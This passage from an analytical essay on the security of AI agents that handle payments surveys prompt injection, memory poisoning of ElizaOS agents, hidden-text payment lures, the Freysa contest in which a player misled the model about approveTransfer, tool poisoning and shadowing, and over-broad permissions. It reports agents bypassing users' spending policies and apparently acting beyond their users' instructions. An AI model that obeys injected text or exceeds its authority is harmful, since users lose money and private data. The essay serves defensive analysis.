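Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking more reliably. They used simple tasks in which a trusted message sets a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a less trusted message is designed to make the model break it. A second model wrote the hostile messages during training. It tested each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result, so the attacks became harder to resist as the defence improved. An ordinary program scored the responses, which avoided the mistakes a model might make as a judge. Other tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, to discourage GPT-5-Mini from refusing everything.

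Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model's responses, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model lost fairly little usefulness. When judges compared its answers with those of o1, an older OpenAI model, it won 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed. This is a better result than Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning, and it suggests that developers can get separation without making a model much less useful.

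It is weaker evidence against David C's conclusion, because after the training human testers still got the model to break a trusted rule in about 12% of cases. GPT-5-Mini was also a small model, and larger ones may do better. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls reliable ranking "a key part of safe deployment", which seems about right. But leading models still had the problem last month. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten of them, and nine bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps.

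A more radical approach changes how text enters the model. *ASIDE*, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, rotates the embedding of every token that comes from data by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "pay" in a stranger's email therefore has a different embedding from "pay" in the owner's request. The software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't avoid it by imitating the markers that normally separate instructions from data.

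The researchers applied this to several small open models and trained them on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of similar models that relied on markers. Injections also succeeded less often, with the average success rate falling from 14.7% to 4.9% in one test but only from 45% to 36% in another.

This undermines the premise that a model must process instructions and data in the same way, but not the rest of the argument. The rotation marks which text is data, but the model still has to learn how to use that information. Zverev and colleagues also assume that the software can distinguish instructions from data in advance, as an email client could. Even perfect separation would not protect the invoice agent from a false invoice, because the account number can cause harm while the model treats it purely as data.

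Training and design changes can make prompt injections much less common. But neither yet guarantees protection regardless of what the attacker writes, as parameterised queries do against SQL injection.

### Injected text that acts later

An injection can take effect in a later session than the one in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves the text to its long-term memory, the software may put it back into the context window days later, during a different task and perhaps for a different user. The text then looks like part of the agent's own history. This is often called memory poisoning or memory injection.

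Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study led by researchers at Princeton University, examined ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that can trade cryptocurrency and use social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million in total, according to the researchers. They describe what such an agent has before it at time t as

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ),

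where p is the user's prompts, d is data from outside, k is fixed knowledge and h is the history of past interactions. An attacker can interfere with different parts of this. Direct injection alters p, indirect injection alters d, and memory injection alters h.

The researchers began with a simple indirect injection. They gave an ElizaOS agent a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X, and had it respond to replies to its posts. Playing the attacker, they posted a reply asking for a transfer, and the agent sent 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then, in a repeat, on the real Ethereum network. They then stopped the attack by adding labels around outside text and an instruction to treat it as untrusted.

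The same defence failed against false memories. ElizaOS stored its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one shared history. The researchers used a conversation on Discord, a chat service, to add a false record to that history. When a user later asked the agent on X to transfer some cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the researchers' address. The demonstration used a test network.

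Past behaviour could mislead the agent even without a false record. If the owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, none of the defensive prompts that the researchers tried on X blocked a malicious transfer request. The earlier transfer apparently made the new one look normal. An agent needs to learn from precedent to be useful, but ElizaOS had no independent way to check whether the owner wanted the new transfer.

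Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench to see whether the problem went beyond one framework. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading tokens or voting in a blockchain-based organisation, and 564 attacks on them. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave each model the same core attack text either in data returned by a tool or in a summary of past activity retrieved from memory.

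More capable models resisted both forms of injection better. Injection through tool results almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but memory injection still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model. Prompts that told the agent to be careful, or to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction, helped a good deal against injection through tool results but much less against memory injection. The confirmation rule was only text in the context window, like the false memories, some of which suggested that confirmation was unnecessary.

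If anything, the comparison gave injection through tool results an advantage, because the researchers presented those attacks in the most persuasive wrapping they knew of and introduced the memories with a neutral phrase. But the memory figures apply only if the attacker has already got the text into memory and the software retrieves it at the right moment. An attack on a real agent would have to meet both conditions, so its overall success rate would be lower than 55%. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

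Training helped here too. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B, a smaller open model, on about 2,200 blockchain requests with added memory injections and 3,000 ordinary ones. On a simpler set of single-step tasks, the number of successful attacks fell from 103 out of 121 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%), while the model's performance on the tasks improved slightly. Defensive prompts stopped only about 30% of attacks. The fine-tuning result is impressive for a modest amount of training, but it covers only short tasks and attacks of the same general kind as those in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training would presumably try a different kind of attack.

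### Campaigns against agents that can pay

By mid-2026, people outside research laboratories were attempting indirect prompt injection to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler around the start of July, describes two campaigns on the open web.

In one attack, the attackers set up a website that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. They tried to get it high up in search results, where a programmer's agent might find it while trying to fix an error. Text hidden from human visitors presented a payment of about $3 by card, or 0.0012 ether, as a routine step towards obtaining a licence key. The visible part of the page contained a similar demand, so the attackers were not relying on agents alone. Zscaler linked the site to ten software repositories under one GitHub account, which led to similar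 sites with other pretexts.

Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which could browse the web and make payments, running it on 26 models in turn. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama. The money was not real. Zscaler had given the agent no spending limit and told it to operate independently, to measure the greatest possible exposure. Many real agents would have needed their users' approval before paying.

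The attack was a real attempt, and some models fell for it in a test, but it is unknown whether any agent outside a test paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier schemes. The wallet would not show any card payments.

Other accounts have blurred this distinction. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry dated 3 July in a public database of AI incidents, says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and Zscaler's findings don't support that claim.

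SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, said the small amounts could be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's usual spending limits. The invoice agent's €500 limit would not stop such small payments, even if ordinary software enforced it, and an attacker can profit by collecting $3 from each of many agents.

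The other campaign aimed to gain models' trust rather than an immediate payment. Its site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text meant to persuade models that the site was DeBank's official address. None of the 26 models accepted the site as genuine when they could compare it with the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when Zscaler supplied other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when Zscaler supplied only the fake site. Zscaler removed the payment tool for this test and does not report any victims.

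## Tools whose meaning the model gets wrong

The attacks in the previous section relied on text that an agent fetched while working. A model also reads text about its tools before it fetches anything. If that text is wrong, or the model misreads it, a tool that works correctly can still do harm.

Under MCP, the open standard for connecting agents to tools, the model chooses tools from their descriptions and from the results of earlier calls, without seeing the code behind them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often a tool's description and its code disagree. If Φ is what a tool does and Ψ is its set of side effects, the description and the code are inconsistent when

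Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed).

A description therefore fails if it gets the tool's function wrong or leaves out a side effect.

The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 real servers and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. The model flagged mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The model's accuracy on a smaller test set implies that it wrongly flags about 4% of tools whose descriptions match their code, so the true share of mismatches may be closer to 8%.

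In the most common mismatch, the description overstated what the code did. One tool placed orders on the MAX cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order, but the code submitted orders without waiting for approval. A model given this description would have had good reason not to ask the user for approval itself.

A false description is only one reason a model might misunderstand a tool. If the firm from the earlier examples gives its invoice agent new tools, at least four things could go wrong.

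| Fault | How it could affect the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The description carries hidden instructions | The description of a tool for checking bank details leads the model to send it unrelated invoices |
| Two tools are easy to confuse | One tool saves a payment as a draft and another sends it, and the model picks the wrong one |
| The tool changes after approval | The owner approves an invoice reader, and its provider later adds code that copies every invoice to a stranger |
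| The description is true but the values are wrong | The payment tool takes amounts in cents, as its description states, but the model enters 420 for a €420 bill and the cleaning company gets €4.20 |

### The Freysa contest

Someone can also talk a model into misreading a tool. The best-known example is a public game built around Freysa, an AI agent that went online on 22 November 2024 with control of a pool of cryptocurrency and a rule never to release it (Coinspeaker, *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole*, 2024). Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to break the rule would win the pool.

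Under the rule, sending the money would mean failure whatever anyone said, and nothing could change this. The first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a limit of $4,500. Most of each fee went into the pool. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), one player posed as a security auditor and another argued that releasing the money would build trust between humans and AI, but neither succeeded.

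The agent paid out money through a function called "approveTransfer". The eventual winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, misled the model about this function instead of arguing against its rule. The player said the function could also authorise incoming money, then offered to donate $100 to the pool. The model called the function, apparently to accept the donation, and released the whole pool of $47,316.05. By then 195 players had made 482 attempts. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* later reported that the last message cost $449.22.

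The players had agreed to the rules, their fees had funded the prize, and the game promised the money to anyone who could obtain it. *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, therefore seems wrong to class the result as harm to property. But the same mistake by an agent holding a firm's money would cause a real loss.

The rule was clear and stayed in place throughout, and the function transferred money when the model called it, as its developers intended. But the rule concerned the decision to send money, and the model had to work out for itself that calling this function would send it. The model in effect confused the real tool with one the player had made up, which received money. Once it did, the rule no longer seemed to apply to the call.

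Changing any of the three parts might have prevented this. The instructions could have stated that the function only pays money out, a model that was harder to mislead might have rejected the player's account of it, and a second check in the tool could have compared the direction of the payment with the model's stated purpose. Players also won the next round, worth $12,920.08, in a similar way, so the first result was probably not a fluke. But the organisers had little reason to make Freysa unbeatable, because few people would pay to play a game that nobody could win. The contest shows that this failure can happen, but is weak evidence of how often it would happen to an agent whose developers were trying hard to prevent it.

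### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Freysa's players had to send messages to the agent to influence it. A tool's provider can influence an agent more easily, because the provider writes text that the model treats as guidance on how to act. In April 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs showed that this text could contain hostile instructions, an attack they called tool poisoning. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two demonstrations with Cursor, a popular programming agent.

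The researchers first connected Cursor to a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Text in the tool's description led the agent to send private files, including login credentials, to the tool's provider. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show everything the call contained, so the user was approving something quite different from what the agent was about to do.

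In the other demonstration, the agent also had a legitimate tool for sending email. The hostile tool's description made the model use the email tool to send messages to the researchers, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing". The agent did not need to call the hostile tool, because the tool's description was already in the context window. A test of either tool's code would have found nothing wrong, because the hostile tool added numbers correctly and the email tool sent each message to the address it received.

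Invariant Labs sells protection for agents, and its demonstrations did not measure how often such attacks succeed. A later benchmark, MCPTox, tested this with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), 20 common agent set-ups generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. This may be because a model that follows instructions well also follows the ones in a poisoned description.

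*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, using WebMCP, a system that lets websites offer tools to agents. In three of the tests that relied on misleading descriptions, the attacks' average success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer models. But two attacks that exploited the way websites register their tools still succeeded at least 94% of the time on average. Models that interpret descriptions better can help against deceptive text, but they can't fix a registration process that lets hostile tools onto the list.

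How often criminals use tool poisoning is less clear. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) calls it the most prevalent and damaging weakness in the software that connects to MCP servers, but bases this on an analysis of possible threats, not a count of attacks. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that attackers had used such techniques against a growing range of business agents that year, but it did not name any affected organisation.

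### Tools that change after approval

Microsoft illustrated the problem with a hypothetical finance team whose agent handles invoices (The Hacker News, 2026). The team approves an outside tool for checking suppliers' bank details. The provider later changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. When an analyst next asks about a supplier, the agent includes a summary of 30 unpaid invoices in its request to the tool, and the provider passes it on to an attacker.

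The team had allowed every step, including the agent reading invoices and contacting the outside tool, and the analyst asking about suppliers. But the tool's description has changed since the team approved it. Invariant Labs warned of such changes in 2025 and recommended that the connecting software store a digital fingerprint of each approved description so that it can detect any alteration.

A provider can also change a tool's code without changing its description. In September 2025 somebody did this to postmark-mcp, a package on npm (a public library of JavaScript software). The package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its publisher was impersonating Postmark, which said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package". The package worked normally for 15 versions, but from version 1.0.16 it also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.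 *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of security flaws, confirms the change.

The security company Koi discovered the fault and called the server the first known malicious MCP server in real use. The publisher had introduced the fault by adding a single line of code. The agent's model could not detect the change, because its requests still listed only the intended recipients and the tool still reported success.

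Koi's estimate of the damage was guesswork, as Koi acknowledged. It assumed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads, and a download does not show that anyone used the package. The publisher first released the package on 15 September and altered it two days later, according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*, so it had little time to become the long-trusted part of developers' daily work that Koi described. Most users probably trusted Postmark's name more than the package's record.

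### Wrong tools and wrong values

The remaining two faults can occur without an attacker, though an attacker can exploit them. Even recent models quite often choose the wrong tool when the correct tool's name or description is unfamiliar. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on about 1,000 requests in six versions. One version kept the original tools. The others changed the correct tool's name, description or inputs, or added tools with similar names, but always left a correct tool available.

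GPT-6.1 Sol made the fewest mistakes. With the original tools, it chose a wrong or non-existent tool 3.9% of the time. This rose to 9.1% when the researchers reworded the descriptions, 13.6% when they added tools with similar names, and 19.6% when they replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one with a different name.

The researchers attribute these errors to habits the models acquired in training. To test this, they removed the list of tools and asked six open models ten times per request which tool they would call. On average, a model's most common answer made up between 61% and 78% of its replies. The researchers then offered tools that either matched that answer or did the same job under a different name. A small Llama model erred about 5% of the time when the tool matched. When the name was different, the error rate ranged from 18% for the weakest habits to 79% for the strongest.

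For an agent that handles money, the 13.6% figure is probably more worrying than the 19.6%. A call to a tool that doesn't exist returns an error and no money moves, but a call to an existing tool with a similar name may go through. The models had to answer without extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the mistakes. Even so, if a firm tests its agent with one accounting package and then switches to another, the old results may no longer apply.

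Qi and colleagues tested five published methods for correcting the habit on two small open models. All five reduced errors with the original tools but increased errors with the altered ones, so none lowered the average error rate across all six versions. Their own method directs the model's attention back to the current tool descriptions when it detects a conflict with a habit, and it cut that average by 23.6 percentage points. However, it works on the model's internal calculations, so a firm that rents a closed model could not apply it.

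A developer can also reduce confusion by giving the model fewer tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites Anthropic's example of 58 tools whose descriptions took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. Anthropic found that the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong values, especially when tools had similar names. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes showing the model only the tools it needs for its next step. The invoice agent would not see the payment tool until it had checked for an earlier payment. Hiding tools also makes it harder for an attacker to confuse the model deliberately. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests this kind of attack by adding hostile tools whose names resemble those of legitimate ones.

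Wrong values are harder to spot because the model has chosen the right tool and may have understood its description. Software can easily reject some of them, such as a missing account number or a date in the wrong format. MCP requires servers to validate what they receive, and Model Context Protocol (2025) clarified in November that servers should return a failed check to the model as an error it can try to correct. But "420" is a valid number of cents, so a format check would not catch the €4.20 payment to the cleaning company. The software would have to compare the payment with the invoice.

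An attacker may also try to influence the values an agent passes to a tool. FINOS's *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, part of a framework for financial firms, gives the example of a customer service request that leads an agent to change the recipient of a legitimate payment. The agent uses the correct tool, and the false account number is in the correct format.

### What MCP's maintainers have changed

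The July 2026 specification addresses some of these faults. Previously, a server could publish different tools on different connections, so it could have shown one list to an inspector and another to a user. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that tool lists may no longer vary by connection. They may still vary with the caller's permissions and change over time.

Servers that say they support change announcements should announce changes to their tools, but a hostile server could change a tool without announcing it. The tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), does not require users to approve a tool's description again after it changes. It recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call and that the software show the user what a call contains before sending it. Those recommendations would have helped in Invariant Labs' first demonstration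 if the user had read the details.

Tool names can still clash. Each should be unique on its own server, but two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that the connecting software add a prefix identifying the server, but warns against using the server's own name as the prefix, because that may not be unique either.

MCP also lets providers label tools, for example as read-only or as able to destroy data. Software should treat an unlabeled tool as able to destroy data. But a dishonest provider can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification requires software to distrust labels from servers it does not trust. During the original discussion of the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how software could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable".

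In March 2026, the maintainers replied on the Model Context Protocol blog that labels can help decide when to ask the user for confirmation but cannot enforce anything. They also pointed out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what else the agent can do. Labels for trust and sensitive data might help software recognise dangerous combinations of tools, but they were still drafts in the maintainers' 2026 list of proposals.

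### Is this an ordinary supply-chain problem?

This is arguably a familiar problem, since developers have long installed components written by strangers, some of which attackers had tampered with. Invariant Labs compared changed tools to malicious updates on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and Microsoft advises firms to treat every MCP server as part of their supply chain. The usual precautions are to check who publishes a component, keep to a reviewed version and inspect every update.

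The objection is right about postmark-mcp. A conventional program that sent email through the altered package would also have leaked its messages. Under the substitution test, the tool was the faulty component, because replacing it would have removed the harm, while a better model or clearer instructions would not. Staying on an earlier version would have prevented the leak.

The objection applies less well to poisoned descriptions. A conventional program never reads a tool's description, but a model uses it to decide what to do. A poisoned description can therefore be dangerous even in a tool that a scanner looking for malicious code would pass as clean. Supply-chain precautions still help, but the reviewer has to read the descriptions as instructions to the agent. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that software descriptions used to inform people, who could apply their own judgement, whereas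 an agent may act on an inaccurate one without anyone noticing.

Recent classifications also separate these problems. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists tool poisoning separately from supply-chain risk. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) places failures in calling tools among the threats that arise from an agent's interactions, separate from flaws in the model and from one-way attacks by outsiders. How a paper organises its subject doesn't prove much by itself, but Freysa had no dishonest supplier, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose wrong tools when nobody had tampered with them.

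Programmers also misread documentation, for example by confusing euros with cents, but colleagues can check a programmer's interpretation before the program goes into use. A model interprets the tool's description again on each run. Freysa's model refused 481 messages before it misread the function on the 482nd.

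## Permissions wider than the task

An agent's tools can let it do far more than its task requires, even if the model understands them perfectly. On 28 November the invoice agent needed to make one payment of €420 to the cleaning company. Its payment tool could send any amount to any account, up to the firm's bank balance. If the firm had €30,000, the agent could have sent about 71 times what the task required, and the only safeguard was the text in its context window.

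This gap between what the instructions ask for and what the tools allow does no harm by itself, but it determines how much the firm can lose when something else goes wrong, such as when an attacker injects an instruction or the model misreads a tool description.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a computer architect at Key Logic, named a related problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

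Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory. Customers could not write to that directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler special permission to do so. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

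The customer could not overwrite the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and did so on the customer's behalf. It was a deputy because it used its own powers while acting for someone else. It was confused because it had authority from both the customer and Tymshare and no way to separate them.

Neither program malfunctioned. The compiler put the output where the customer had asked, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission correctly. Hardy recalls that each new restriction added to fix the problem broke other legitimate programs, and that the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. The customer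 had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have passed one on.

The invoice agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the firm's bank credentials, and anyone who emails the firm an invoice can influence how it uses them. A fraudster who sends a false invoice has no authority over the firm's account, but the agent does. If the agent pays, the bank receives a valid order from an authorised program, as the operating system did in the compiler's case. The dishonest employee discussed earlier exploits the same weakness by getting the agent to pay a bill that the employee could not have paid alone.

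The compiler, however, accepted a file name in one known place, so a programmer could add a check there. An agent may treat any passage it reads as a request, and it has to read outsiders' invoices to do its job.

Capabilities would therefore solve only part of the agent's problem. Suppose the owner replaces the general payment permission with ten, each for one known supplier's account and with its own limit. The agent then can't pay a fraudster's account. But the model still has to choose which permission to use for each bill, and a misleading email could make it pay the wrong supplier. The loss would be much smaller, and the firm could probably get the money back.

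### Why least privilege is hard with open-ended tasks

Those ten permissions follow least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. Computer scientists formulated the rule in the 1970s. It is easiest to follow when a program's steps are fixed, because the developer can list what each one requires.

Let N(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs, and P the set that the agent has. The surplus is P ∖ N(t), meaning everything in P that is not in N(t), and least privilege requires it to be empty. But an owner who sets up an agent once, for tasks t₁ to tₙ, has to choose P so that

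P ⊇ N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ).

During any one task, the agent's excess permissions then include those needed only for its other tasks. The invoice agent can still send payments while answering the owner's question about when the printer lease expires.

Granting permissions separately for each task would avoid this, but N(t) is hard to work out from a request in ordinary language. "Pay this month's invoices under €500" seems to need the agent's four tools and emails received since 1 November. But the agent also needs a browser if one invoice is a link to a supplier's website, and older emails if another mentions a discount agreed in April. To find this out, the owner would have to look through the invoices, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

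A spending permission would also have to specify whether the €500 limit applies to each payment or to the whole month, which the owner's request leaves open. Tools often come with coarse permissions. A mailbox login may give the agent access to every message, including those about salaries, when it needs only three.

A second model could translate each request into a set of permissions. If it used only the owner's words and ran before the agent had read anything from outside, no outsider could influence the result. But it would have to predict what the agent would need, and would sometimes grant too few permissions. Letting it add permissions during the task would reduce these errors, but a stranger's email could then affect which permissions the agent received.

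Removing a permission to reduce one risk can also increase another. A cautious owner might not want the agent to see the firm's private bank transactions, but without access to them the agent would have paid the stationer the same €180 twice.

### Harmless permissions that become dangerous together

An owner might review every permission separately and still miss a dangerous combination. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools and 1,140 groups of three. That is far more than anyone will examine one by one, so it helps to know which kinds of combination to look for.

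Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put text where the agent will read it, and that text can lead the agent to fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three blocks that route.

The invoice agent already has two of them. Its mailbox and bank records are private, and outsiders write the emails and invoices it reads. It has no tool for sending messages, although each payment carries a short reference that the payee can read. Suppose the owner adds a tool for replying to suppliers to ask about missing details. The tool looks harmless by itself, and reading the bank records was fairly harmless while the agent had almost no way to pass them on, but together these permissions let a supplier obtain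 the firm's bank transactions by email.

But Willison's combination is a test for data theft, and a firm can lose money without revealing any private data. For example, its agent could pay a fraudster's false invoice.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change the state of something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Sending a payment changes the state of a bank account, so it counts as the third property even if no information leaves the firm.

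The table applies both tests to four versions of the invoice agent.

| Version of the agent | Willison's combination | Meta's rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads email, invoices and bank records, and pays | Barely present, through payment references | All three properties, so it needs supervision | It pays a false invoice |
| Can also reply to suppliers | Fully present | All three properties, so it needs supervision | It also sends out bank records |
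| Lists payments for the owner to make | Absent | Two properties | The owner pays a false invoice from the list |
| Pays from a list the owner types, and reads nothing that outsiders wrote | Absent | Two properties | It pays a bill twice, or sends €4.20 instead of €420 |

The last version satisfies Meta's rule but can still lose the firm's money, because the rule is meant to limit prompt injection. An owner who used it as a general test of whether an agent may handle money would overlook all the mistakes an agent can make without an attacker.

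Even for prompt injection, the result of applying Meta's rule depends on what counts as a sensitive system. An agent might browse the web and spend from a prepaid card, with no access to private data. If the card is not a sensitive system, the agent has only two of the properties and may work unsupervised, yet it could fall for a page like the one Zscaler found, with its $3 licence fee. It seems better to treat anything that can spend money as sensitive. Every agent that can pay then has two of the properties already, so under Meta's rule it should not read outsiders' text without supervision.

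Applying the rule to each session separately also leaves a gap, because memory carries information from one session to the next, as the false memories in the ElizaOS experiments showed. A developer would have to treat the agent's memory as an untrustworthy input whenever it could contain text from outsiders.

Both tests also ignore amounts. An agent that can spend €5 gets the same result as one that can spend €50,000, though the owner would presumably want to supervise the second far more closely. The tests are still useful because a reviewer can apply them with little more than a list of the agent's tools and data sources, without predicting what the model will do.

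### Agents logged in with customers' passwords

Some bank customers have given agents more authority than either test would allow. On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that major US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally agreed to this and supplied their own login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. The agents were "unauthorized" mainly in that the banks had not approved them. The next day, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quoted Mills as saying that many cases were simply customers handing over a username or password.

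More alarmingly, the report describes agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from unnamed people and Mills gives no figures for the number of agents or any losses. Many banks also cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. A bank that sees a transfer but not the customer's request cannot directly check whether the agent followed it.

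Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", while people familiar with its decision said it had begun blocking outside agents. Both statements can be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution and an agent that logs in with its user's consent is not obviously rogue.

An agent that logs in with a customer's bank password can do whatever the customer can, because the bank's software checks only whether the login details are right. The customer may have asked only how much they spent on groceries, but the agent may also be able to add payees, move savings or change the contact address. Some banks require a further check before certain actions, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, which helps unless the agent can also read the codes.

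Giving an agent the customer's password also makes its access hard to manage. The customer cannot withdraw that access without changing the password, and the bank's records may look the same whether the customer or the agent made a payment, which complicates any dispute over who should bear a loss. With a separate credential for the agent, the bank could tell the agent's payments from the customer's and restrict the agent to certain accounts and actions. The customer could cancel the credential without affecting anything else.

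The banks mainly object that they have not vetted these agents and cannot predict what the agents will do, especially if a user has let them buy things or move money. Several banks, including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, have responded with restrictions. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their login details to anyone. Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, reported similar advice on 28 October.

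There is also a good case for letting customers use agents. The money and records are theirs, and they may already rely on an accountant or a relative to help with them. An agent could be especially valuable to someone who finds a bank's website hard to use because of a disability or limited English. It could also find a savings account that pays more at a rival bank, so a bank's caution may also serve its commercial interest. Blocking agents may not stop customers from sharing passwords. If a bank blocks the agents that identify themselves and offers no alternative, customers will have a reason to choose agents that appear to be human users.

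This argument supports giving agents access, but not through passwords. The banks are right about passwords, because a password lets an agent do everything the customer can, and almost no task needs all of that. Their case for excluding agents is weaker, and some of the executives who spoke to Mills accepted that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, and budgeting apps such as Quicken already use it. Read-only access stops an agent from making payments from the account, which is the danger that worries the banks most, but it doesn't remove Willison's combination. Account records are private and can contain text from outsiders, as the two-cent payment in the bunq test showed. If the agent can also send email or open web pages, it has everything it needs to leak the customer's financial data.

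Read-only access also doesn't help a customer who wants an agent to pay bills. A bank could offer that customer something like Binance's sub-accounts for outside agents, where the agent can use only the money the user has put in. A customer might put €300 a month into one for household bills. The agent could still pay the wrong company, but it could not empty the customer's savings.

### The Binance theft

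Binance lost about $6.34 billion in digital assets on 29 October 2026, in a theft that involved one of its own AI tools. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies involvement. The public evidence doesn't establish that the tool had excessive permissions, so the theft can't be counted as the largest example so far of that problem.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but not AI. It reported no evidence that anyone had obtained the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. A longer report on 3 November did mention the AI tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) give this sequence of events from that report.

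- **June.** An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues.
- **September.** Someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a job platform. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malicious software to a work computer.
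- **20 October.** The attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one they found a token, a digital credential, with permission to deploy software.
- **29 October.** Using stolen credentials, the attackers ran a script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they then moved on to bitcoin and others.

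Binance reported that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, and it promised to cover the losses itself.

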